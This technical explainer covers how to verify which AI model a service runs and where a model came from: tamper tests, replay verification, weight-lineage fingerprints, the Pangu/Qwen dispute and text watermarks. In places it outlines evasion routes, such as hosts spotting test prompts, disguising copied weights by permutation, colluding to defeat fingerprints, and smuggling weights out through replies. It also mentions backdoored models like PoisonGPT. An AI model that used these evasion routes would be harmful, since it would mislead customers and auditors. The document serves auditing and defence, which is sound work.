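In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that were running the model they claimed. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 should have failed by chance, so most of the 11 mismatches probably reflect real differences. But four of them pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap, so LLMmap may have confused closely related models in some of these cases.

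An endpoint that matched the claimed model could still perform much worse than the official service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam benchmark, compared with 84% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. They call it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint matched a different model, but say that a mismatch doesn't prove the operator's intent.

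### Why a result can mislead

A host may recognise the test prompts, as in benchmark evasion. ESF's optimised prompts look like gibberish, so a host could easily pick them out. Their average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was about 5.6 million, compared with 20 for ordinary text of the same length. Bai and colleagues made the prompts more natural, which reduced perplexity to 66 but also reduced detection with five prompts to 93.4%. Hiding the prompts inside longer ordinary text lowered perplexity further, to about 43, and they say detection stayed comparably high.

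Leaked prompts are another danger. When Bai and colleagues trained an altered model to preserve its answers to half of the prompts, testing with a single prompt from that half no longer detected the change, while detection with the other prompts fell only slightly. Developers therefore need a large supply of secret prompts and should retire any they have used with an untrusted host.

An honest service can fail the test if the developer releases a new version of the model under the same name, because the old reference samples no longer describe the current model. The assessor can watch for this by comparing the service's replies with its earlier ones, but can't tell from a difference whether the host updated the model openly, replaced it secretly or changed a setting. A pass applies only to the period of the test, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller could change models the next day.

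Ordinary differences between machines can also make an honest service fail the test. Cai and colleagues note that the distance between two unmodified copies of the same model can be quite large when they run on different software. The reference samples should therefore cover every configuration the assessor considers acceptable, but a wider range makes small changes harder to detect.

Some changes may be too narrow for any of these tests to detect, since a backdoor can leave ordinary replies almost unchanged. ESF and RESF detected their test backdoors without knowing the trigger because the training that implanted the backdoors also changed the answers to sensitive prompts. Neither team tested a direct edit of a few weights, such as the one in PoisonGPT, which might change those answers less.

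### Recomputing replies on trusted hardware

A stronger method checks whether the advertised model would have produced a particular reply. The service picks each token using random numbers, which a program computes from a starting value called the seed. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same numbers, run a trusted copy of the model and see which token should have come out at each step.

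In the version that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ. The program adds a random number gᵢ, scaled by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The verifier calculates the same totals and measures how far the total for the service's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the verifier's copy gives "overcast" a total of 2.31 and "grey" 2.30. If the service wrote "grey", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs known to use the claimed model.

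The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position and is typically three to five times faster than generating the reply again.

With a shared seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives, so a dishonest provider has very little room to alter the output undetected. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit quantization from honest service almost perfectly with 300 tokens, about the length of a few paragraphs. Very small changes were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of processor. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 was then hard to distinguish from 1.0.

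Recomputation also works better against a provider that diverts only some queries, because the verifier can judge each reply separately. If 1% of replies come from another model, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The threshold for flagging a reply must be strict, however, because each of the 300 checks could produce a false alarm.

Rinberg and colleagues designed their system for a developer who fears that an intruder has taken over its servers and is smuggling out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. They estimate that checking replies this way would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The same checks would reveal a replaced model or a serving bug.

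The system depends on several assumptions: the verification server and its copy of the model are genuine, a tamper-evident log records every prompt, reply and seed, and nobody outside the verification process can predict or influence which replies it will check. A developer can meet these conditions within its own data centre, perhaps by keeping the verification server almost entirely disconnected from other machines. Because the provider of a closed model holds the logs and weights, its customers would have to rely on an outside auditor with access to both.

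Customers can check a host more easily when the model is open-weight, because they can replay the answers on their own copy. Setting the temperature to zero removes the need for a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in a small study of companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B. The customer can choose which replies to check after receiving them, so the host can't pass by recognising a list of test questions, although it could still treat all temperature-zero requests differently.

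Cryptographic proofs would let a customer verify a reply without trusting a verification server or holding the weights, but they are far too slow for ordinary use. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needs about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Hardware attestation is much faster. In a test by Cai and colleagues, secure hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. However, the provider has to agree to offer attestation.

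## Establishing whether one model was derived from another

A lineage test checks whether one model descends from another. It should give the same result after fine-tuning, quantization or months of further training, whereas the tamper tests in the last two sections should detect even the smallest edit. ESF's sensitive prompts, for example, would be a poor way to trace a fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning changes the model's answers to them.

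Many people who upload models don't say which model they built on. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no parent model listed.

An assessor who has both models' weights can compare them directly, which is usually the better option because ordinary fine-tuning barely changes most weights. If the suspect model is only available as an online service, the assessor has to query it and look for traces of the parent model in its answers. This takes many more steps, and heavy training can erase the traces.

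The simplest weight comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B and its 16-bit parent, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. This comparison is enough when uploaders aren't hiding a model's origin, but those who are can rearrange the weights beforehand to lower the score.

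### How a copy can be disguised

Inside a language model, each token becomes a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer multiplies those numbers by its weights. The order of the positions in the list, often called neurons, is arbitrary. Suppose the list is (3, 5) and the weights are (2, 1), which gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. Three changes leave that result alone:

- swapping both the numbers and the weights: 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11
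- flipping the sign of a number and its weight: (−3) × (−2) + 5 × 1 = 11
- doubling the numbers and halving the weights: 6 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 11.

If someone reorders thousands of positions consistently throughout a model, the model still gives the same answers. But its weights no longer line up with the original's, so the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights drops towards zero.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, worked out which disguises a model can tolerate. Most models normalise the list of numbers before each layer uses it, and in general only reordering, sign flips and a common rescaling pass through that step intact. The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, also tolerate certain rotations. If model B is a disguised copy of model A, its embeddings E and its query and key matrices W therefore have the form

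E_B = c · E_A · P · D + error

W_B = (1/c) · U · W_A · P · D + error

P reorders the positions, D flips signs, c rescales and U rotates. The error terms account for changes from later training. The derivation assumes that whoever copied the model wants to preserve its behaviour, including how strongly its tokens attend to one another.

### Realigning and comparing the weights

AWM, short for Accurate Weight-Matrix Fingerprint, first undoes the reordering and sign flips. To do this, it takes the embeddings of the tokens that both models share and arranges each model's embeddings in a matrix, with one row per token and one column per embedding dimension. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every column of A's matrix and every column of B's.

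Matching the columns is a linear assignment problem, which means pairing each column of A with a different column of B so that the total similarity, ignoring signs, is as high as possible. Suppose A's first column has similarities of 0.02 and −0.97 with B's two columns, and A's second column has 0.95 and 0.04. Pairing A's first column with B's second and A's second with B's first gives a total of 1.92, while the other pairing gives 0.06. The minus sign on 0.97 shows that someone also flipped the sign of that column. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing for thousands of columns. About 100 shared tokens are enough for AWM to work. If the models have different numbers of layers, AWM pairs the layers in the same way.

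The rotations remain, and estimating them would mean fitting millions of extra numbers. AWM avoids this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that rotations don't affect. Let X and Y be the realigned matrices from the two models, with one row for each of the m positions. Then

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where K = XXᵀ, L = YYᵀ and

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²

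K is a table of the dot products between every two rows of X, and L is the same for Y. Rotating all the rows of X together changes the weights but not these products, since (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The matrix H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts averages, and the trace, tr, multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds the results. CKA therefore resembles a correlation between the tables, and any rescaling cancels out. It depends on the order of the rows, so the realignment has to come first.

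Ordinary CKA tends to give unrelated matrices a score above zero. AWM replaces HSIC with an unbiased version,

HSICᵤ(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + sum(K₀) · sum(L₀) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2 · sum(K₀L₀) / (m − 2)] / (m(m − 3))

where K₀ and L₀ are the tables with their diagonals set to zero, and "sum" adds up all the entries. This matters a great deal in practice. With the ordinary version, fine-tuned models scored about 18 standard deviations above unrelated ones, and with the unbiased version about 356. AWM's final score is the average size of the result over all the query and key matrices. The whole comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

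### How much a perfect result proves

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 derived pairs, with ten pairs for each of six kinds of change:

- fine-tuning
- continued pretraining, on up to 5.5 trillion tokens
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers
- extension to images, audio or video
- pruning, which removes parts of a model
- upcycling, which copies parts of a model to build a larger "mixture of experts" that uses only some of its parts for each token.

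The evaluation of AWM also included 90 unrelated pairs formed from ten models of about 7 billion parameters and ten of about 13 billion. AWM perfectly separated the derived pairs from the unrelated ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an older weight comparison called HuRef detected 87% of the derived pairs, and REEF, which compares internal activity, detected 30%. REEF gave some unrelated pairs a similarity above 95%.

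Zero errors in 90 pairs doesn't establish a very low false-positive rate. A method that wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 30 (3.3%) would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 90 independent pairs. The actual uncertainty is larger because these pairs aren't independent. They come from only 20 models, each of which appears in nine pairs. The false-positive rate matters most when an assessor searches for an unknown parent, because the search involves many comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir's reference database has 37 base models, so at 3.3% per independent comparison, a search would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one false match.

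The scores are more reassuring than the count, because no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, while fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 mostly scored above 99%. A score that high would be hard to explain by chance. Heavily altered models are harder to identify. Converting the published standard deviations back into similarities gives about 38% for a Qwen model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, and only about 4% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama pruned from one with 8 billion. A threshold low enough to catch the pruned Llama risks flagging an unusual unrelated pair. The 60 derived models were ordinary releases, so the test measured resistance to further training more than resistance to deliberate disguise.

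Later results support this. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), AWM scored at least 0.998 on seven pairs of related models, even with noise added to the weights, and close to zero on independent models.

A model can also have several parents, because people often merge fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. The merged weights y are approximately a weighted sum of the parents' weights xᵢ, y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, and an assessor can solve for the proportions αᵢ. Bin Adil and Aamir first subtract the weights of the parents' common ancestor, since the parents are otherwise too similar to tell apart. For one merge with a published recipe, they recovered the proportions to within 0.011.

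Distillation leaves no such trace in the weights, because the new model learns from the old one's answers and inherits none of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a weight test that correctly classified distilled models as unrelated. A text watermark can sometimes reveal distillation.

### Fingerprints implanted before release

If the suspect's weights aren't available, a developer who planned ahead can use an implanted fingerprint. But a rival could question a published model, note down some of its unusual answers and claim to have implanted them. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to prevent this by letting a hash choose the answers:

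1. The developer prepares ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, a program hashes the question together with the full set of questions and the answer list. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the answer.
3. The developer trains the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary questions so that the rest of its behaviour stays the same.
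4. To claim a suspect model, the developer reveals the questions and the list. Anyone can recompute the right answers and put the questions to the model. Two correct answers out of ten are enough.

An unrelated model gave a required answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, it would get at least two of ten answers right by chance about 4.5 times in 100,000.

Claimants can't choose the answers because the hash determines them. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the probability of guessing all ten is at most (1/256)¹⁰, but their test requires only two. A dishonest claimant could pick questions that the model already answers with phrases from the list, then shuffle the list and recompute the hashes until two answers match. Each shuffle would succeed about once in 1,500 tries, so an ordinary computer could find a match quickly. A court or arbitrator should also ask for proof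 that the claimant registered the questions and answer list before the model's release, when nobody else could have searched for matches.

A thief could also train their own fingerprint into a stolen copy, so that it carries both parties' fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by testing the earliest public version of the model, which carries only the developer's fingerprint.

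Fine-tuning weakens these fingerprints but usually doesn't remove them. After Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical conversations, the number of trials needed for a 99% chance of two correct answers rose from one to as many as 25. In the worst case, a related model fine-tuned on general instructions and told to start every reply with "ANSWER:" required 270 trials. Quantization to 8 bits had almost no effect. Paraphrasing every reply with another model left only two of the ten fingerprints working, which is just enough for a claim.

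When a developer proves a claim, dishonest hosts learn the questions it used, so it needs many of them, as with ESF's prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to implant thousands of questions and answers in a model. Implanting too many random answers damages the model, so the method chooses unusual but sensible ones. It ranks the possible next tokens by probability, excludes the top ones that together make up 80% of the total, and picks at random from the next three. For example, the model might learn to answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for Germany's official language.

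Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B with little loss of performance. When they implanted 8,192 and then fine-tuned the model on general instructions, more than 60% survived. The drawback of sensible answers is that an unrelated model may give them too. If it matches each answer with a probability of at most 1/k, the chance that it matches more than m out of M is at most

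exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, this gives 24% for more than 6 matches out of 10, but less than one in a million for more than 60 out of 100. The assessor therefore needs a long list of questions, even if most of the fingerprints survive.

A developer can also give each business partner a copy with different fingerprints, which would help trace a leak like Mistral's. Partners could collude to avoid detection by comparing their copies' answers and refusing any question on which the answers differ. Nasery and colleagues counter this by assigning each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, so that colluding partners share some fingerprints and can't spot them by comparison. In simulations with three colluders, this method almost always identified at least one of them when there were more than about 2,000 fingerprints in total.

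### Fingerprints found after release

Most published models have no implanted fingerprint, and nobody can add one to copies that people have already downloaded. LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, looks for preferences that the model already has. Each prompt asks for a random word, followed by a string of text that a program has optimised so that the model slightly prefers one particular word to another, say "river" to "lamp". If z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for the two words, the program minimises

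−log σ(z₁ − z₂) + α|z₁ − z₂| + β · max(0, log Σ e^(zₖ) − z₁)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the sum covers every other token. The first term favours "river" and the second keeps its lead small, since an unrelated model is unlikely to reproduce a narrow preference. The third makes all other words improbable, which helps the preference survive further training.

About 300 such prompts form the fingerprint. The assessor counts how many of the preferences the suspect model shares and compares the result with a threshold based on models known to be unrelated. If the service returns token probabilities, 300 queries are enough. Otherwise, the assessor sends each prompt about 100 times, or about 30,000 queries in all.

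Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of five open-weight models. Using only the text of the answers, it detected 87% to 96% of the further-trained versions and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the original model, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. LLMmap, the program used in the study of resellers, detected 79% of the further-trained versions of one Llama model, with a false-positive rate of 8%, and did far worse on quantized ones. Most of the versions that LLMPrint missed had also lost much of their general ability. However, someone who obtains the prompts and word pairs can train the preferences away completely.

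A derived model can stop answering like its parent. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by their single-word answers. By this measure, an NVIDIA model with a documented Llama ancestor was closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama model. A service whose answers don't match those of a suspected parent may therefore still run a model derived from it, and comparing the weights could show this.

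### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measures the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer. This gives each model four curves showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth, and the paper calculates how closely two models' curves correlate.

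Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, while most other pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The weights in the two models' feed-forward layers also had similar patterns. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had upcycled Qwen and then trained it further. They pointed to an earlier mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen. Its curves still resembled those of the smaller model. Zhang (2025), of the news site TMTPost, reported that the accusers also found a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code.

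Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It also said the team had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

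The 0.927 correlation between Pangu and Qwen was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove derivation. Each curve has one point per layer, which reduces millions of weights to a single number. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is not far above what related training methods can produce. Zeng and colleagues tried the method on their 150 model pairs, which did not include the Pangu-Qwen pair. It detected 75% of derived models at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 30% of those with continued pretraining. Derived pairs scored on average 1.4 standard deviations above unrelated ones, compared with 303 for AWM.

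The other evidence is also ambiguous. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can run its own weights with someone else's code. Pangu has a different tokenizer from Qwen. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave the unmatched tokens random starting values, but offer no evidence.

Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers. A sound test would need:

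- the exact weight files of both models, with their hashes, and published code for the comparison
- a method that compares the weights themselves and allows for reordering and upcycling, with a threshold fixed in advance
- many unrelated models of similar size, depth and design, to show how much similarity arises by chance
- known upcycled models, to show that the method can detect this kind of copying
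- an independent group to run the test.

The number of unrelated models needed depends on how serious the accusation is. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. Huawei could also have provided evidence that outsiders lacked, such as the random starting weights, early saved versions and training logs. If the model began from random weights, its earliest versions should not resemble Qwen.

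### What a match leaves open

Most similarity scores are symmetric, so a match doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from a third. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a fine-tuned model matches two closely related versions of Mistral 7B about equally well. Release dates or dated hashes can help establish which model came first, but the weights contain no record of when someone changed them.

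They also do not show who made the change. A company may have downloaded a derived model from someone who had already removed the original developer's name. Whether anyone broke a licence depends on its terms and on what the company disclosed, since many licences allow people to modify and sell a model as long as they credit its source. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore word their tool's results as "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model, and never as an accusation.

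A match also can't show whether a change was harmful. PoisonGPT differed from GPT-J-6B by a small edit, so a weight comparison would almost certainly identify GPT-J-6B as its parent. It would do the same for a harmless fine-tuned version. To find out whether someone tampered with a derived model, the assessor needs a record of the changes its maker intended or has to search for hidden behaviour.

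## Choosing and embedding a text watermark

If a provider watermarks its AI system's output, an assessor can tell from a few paragraphs whether the system wrote them, without access to any model. The main schemes differ in how strongly the key influences the model's choice of words. A stronger influence makes the watermark easier to detect but can make the model's answers repetitive or less accurate.

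### How a key replaces chance

In place of the random number that normally settles the next token, a watermarking program uses one that it computes from the secret key and the last few tokens of the text, known as the window. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, write the calculation as

R_v = PRF(v, w, K)

where v is a candidate token, w is the window and K is the key. PRF stands for pseudorandom function. It always gives the same result for the same inputs, but the results look random to anyone without the key. The window moves forward as the model writes, so every candidate gets a new number at each step.

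The detector moves the same window through a finished text and recomputes the number for each token. It then checks whether the numbers are higher than would be expected by chance. It needs neither the prompt nor the model.

Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows the digits can tell from the moves that the players used them.

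### Green and red word lists

The green tokens in Puccetti's example come from a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), where the remaining tokens are red. The program adds a bonus δ to the model's score ℓ for every green token before it converts the scores to probabilities:

p̂_v = e^(ℓ_v + δg_v) / Σ_u e^(ℓ_u + δg_u)

Here g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each start at 50% and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%.

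The bonus can reduce text quality when one token is clearly right. In the earlier "Principia…" example, "Mathematica" had a probability of 99% and one wrong word had the other 1%. If only the wrong word is green, the bonus raises its probability to about 7%. According to *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024), the right settings can give a strong watermark with little loss of quality.

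A stricter version bans red tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that 16 tokens would then reach a score of 4, since all of them would be green. But the model could not write "Mathematica" when that word was red.

### A detection worked through

Suppose an assessor has a 400-token answer and half the vocabulary is green at each step. The detector finds 260 green tokens. The score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

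where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Chance alone would give 400 × ½ = 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10. The score is therefore (260 − 200) / 10 = 6. Unmarked text would score that high about once in a billion times.

If the assessor has only 200 tokens and the same share is green, the green count is 130. Unmarked text would average 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z is 4.2. Unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times.

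When half the vocabulary is green, the formula simplifies to z = (2f − 1)√T, where f is the share of green tokens. A passage needs about 178 tokens to reach a score of 4 if 65% of them are green, and 1,600 if 55% are.

Unmarked text around a watermarked passage also lowers the score. If someone pastes the 200-token passage into an essay with 1,800 tokens of their own, about 1,030 of the document's 2,000 tokens are green, and z falls to 1.3. Sander, Chang and colleagues therefore have the detector test many shorter stretches of a document separately.

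The extra tests require a stricter threshold. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), the successor to TextSeal, searches about 4n/L stretches, where n is the length of the document and L is the length of the shortest stretch. For a 2,000-token document and L = 100, that is 80 tests. Multiplying the pasted passage's one-in-90,000 probability by 80 gives about one in 1,100, so the search could still find it.

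### Aaronson's Gumbel-max rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme in 2022 that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The program gives each candidate token a keyed number R between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the candidates have these values:

| Token | Probability p | Keyed number R | R^(1/p) |
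|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| grey | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.564 |
| sugary | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.006 |

The program writes "grey". "Sugary" has the highest keyed number, but its low probability makes the exponent 100, which reduces its value almost to zero.

Across many steps, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The chance that R_v^(1/p_v) falls below a given value r is r^(p_v). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_v, so the chance that all of them fall below r is r^(1 − p_v). Token v therefore wins with probability

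∫₀¹ p_v · r^(p_v − 1) · r^(1 − p_v) dr = p_v

The rule is named after an equivalent form, which adds Gumbel-distributed random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the highest total. Karvonen and colleagues' verifier checks an online service by replaying the same kind of draw, with a seed in place of the key.

To detect the watermark, the assessor recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up the scores

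S = −Σ ln(1 − R_t)

A token with R = 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with R = 0.95 contributes 3.0. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and its total follows a gamma distribution, so the assessor can calculate the false-positive rate directly. TextSeal2 uses the same type of score. In an example by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, the ten scored tokens of "The cat sat on the floor and fell asleep in the sun" add up to 23.9. Unmarked text would reach that total about 4.6 times in 10,000.

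The main drawback is that the key completely determines each choice, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, even if the user asks for another version. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated window produces the same numbers and tends to lead to the same next token.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament:

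1. The program draws a group of candidates at random according to the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear many times. Three rounds require eight candidates.
2. For each round, the key and the window assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.
3. The program pairs the candidates. In each pair, a 1 beats a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners go on to the next round, where they get new values. The model writes the last remaining token.

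Thirty rounds would require about a billion candidates, so the program calculates the effect of each round directly. A round changes the probability of token v from p_v to

p′_v = p_v(1 + g_v − q)

where g_v is the token's 0 or 1 and q is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" start at 50% each. If only "overcast" gets a 1 in the first round, its probability rises to 75%. If only "grey" gets a 1 in the second, "overcast" falls back to about 56%. Each token is equally likely to get a 0 or a 1, so these shifts cancel out on average.

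The detector recomputes the values for every token and round. Their average is about 0.5 in unmarked text and higher in watermarked text. Early rounds provide more evidence because often only one or two different tokens are left in the tournament by the later rounds. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes the open-source version, which detects the watermark with a trained classifier.

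The number of rounds determines how much influence the key has. With only a few rounds, the random draw of candidates still affects the output, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain, which the company announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), lets the provider set a limit on the key's influence. The limit is a fraction β of the entropy at each step. With β = 0 there is no watermark, and raising β gives the key more control. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the calculation:

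1. The key and the window divide the vocabulary into B blocks. They also fill a table of B rows and m columns with random-looking numbers G_bj.
2. The program adds up the model's probabilities for the tokens in each block, which gives P_b.
3. It then calculates a second table, π, which contains a probability for every combination of block and column. It chooses π to make the following sum as large as possible:

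   Σ π(b, j) · G_bj

   Each row of π must add up to P_b and each column to 1/m. The key's influence must also stay within the budget:

   D(π ‖ P × 1/m) ≤ βH(P)

4. The program selects a column J, again using the key. It picks a block with fresh random numbers, giving block b the probability m · π(b, J), and then picks a token within the block according to the model's probabilities.

D measures how far the table departs from one in which the column has no effect on the choice of block. H is the entropy of the model's choice. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and fall into different blocks, the entropy is 1 bit. With β = 0.5, the key can account for half a bit of that entropy. In the simplest case, with two blocks and two columns, this shifts the odds from 50:50 to about 89:11, favouring one word in the first column and the other in the second. Averaged over the columns, each word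 keeps its original probability.

The detector uses the key to rebuild the blocks and the table, then looks up the number for each token's block and selected column. It rescales each number to a value Y between 0 and 1 and sums −ln(1 − Y) over the tokens, which gives the same type of score as Aaronson's scheme.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that this design makes very predictable text harder to watermark. Let Δ be the probability that the model picks a token other than its most likely one. For small Δ, the length of text needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ² for textGrain with a fixed number of columns, and to 1/Δ for Aaronson's rule with the best possible detector. If Δ falls by half, textGrain needs about four times as much text and Aaronson's rule about twice as much.

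The practical difference may be smaller. Aaronson's rule loses most of this advantage when the detector adds up the scores, as in the formula above. The result also describes how the required length grows in the long run, so it doesn't give a detection rate for a particular page of text.

### What "distortion-free" guarantees

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all possible keys, the model picks each token with exactly its original probability:

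average over K of P(next token = v | K) = p_v

Aaronson's rule, SynthID-Text and textGrain meet this definition, while green and red lists don't.

The definition applies to one token at a time. If the same window occurs twice in an answer, the program reuses the same keyed numbers, so the second choice depends on the first in a way that wouldn't happen in ordinary writing. To prevent this, the program can apply the watermark only the first time a window occurs and use ordinary random numbers after that. This also keeps the probability of the whole answer the same on average.

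Even this stronger guarantee does not ensure variety. Under Aaronson's rule, a thousand users who send the same prompt get the same answer. Each user sees an answer that the model could well have given without the watermark, but someone who sends the same prompt ten times to collect story ideas gets the same idea each time.

### Signal strength, variety and speed

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues prove that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy its key removes. If a token has 1 bit of entropy and the provider wants to keep half of it for variety, the detector can get at most half a bit of evidence from that token. A provider who wants both variety and reliable detection therefore needs longer texts.

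TextSeal keeps some variety by switching at random between two keys. Because the key used for each token is unknown at detection, the detector has to average the scores from both, which reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2. TextSeal2 merges the keys into one and mixes the result with fresh random noise. A setting called ρ controls the mixture, and values of about 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93 remove roughly 30%, 50% and 70% of the entropy.

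Watermarking also conflicts with speculative decoding, which many services use to generate text faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. When the large model rejects a token, the program has to draw a replacement from an adjusted set of probabilities. Reusing the same keyed numbers for that draw would distort the text, so earlier schemes often switch to a second key or to ordinary random numbers. This weakens the watermark, because replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's tests.

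Sander, Fernandez and colleagues compared the schemes on an open-weight Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They adjusted the schemes so that all of them produced equally varied answers to everyday questions. The table shows how many 200-token answers the detector found at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Scheme | Ordinary generation | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
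| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The differences between SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 in ordinary generation are within the margin of error. With speculative decoding, textGrain reached 84% when the researchers used OpenAI's own method of combining the two, but the model produced 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta designed TextSeal2 for use with speculative decoding. Meta also had to write its own version of textGrain because OpenAI hadn't released the code, so OpenAI's system may perform differently. According to Rijo, OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it has published no figures.

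The watermarks add little computing time. Google DeepMind measured a 0.57% increase in text generation time with SynthID-Text. Sander, Chang and colleagues report an overhead of at most 0.3% for TextSeal. textGrain has to solve its table at every step, after the model calculates the probabilities and before the model can start on the next token. This took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's main version and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal one.

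A provider also has to decide who can run the detector. Publishing a key lets anyone check a text, but it also gives forgers information they can use. TextSeal2 lets the provider publish one of two keys and keep the other secret. At one setting, a detector using only the public key found 67% of 200-token answers.

### Evidence on quality

A proof that a scheme is distortion-free covers the average over all keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. Faulty code could also break the guarantee. Providers therefore still need to test real output.

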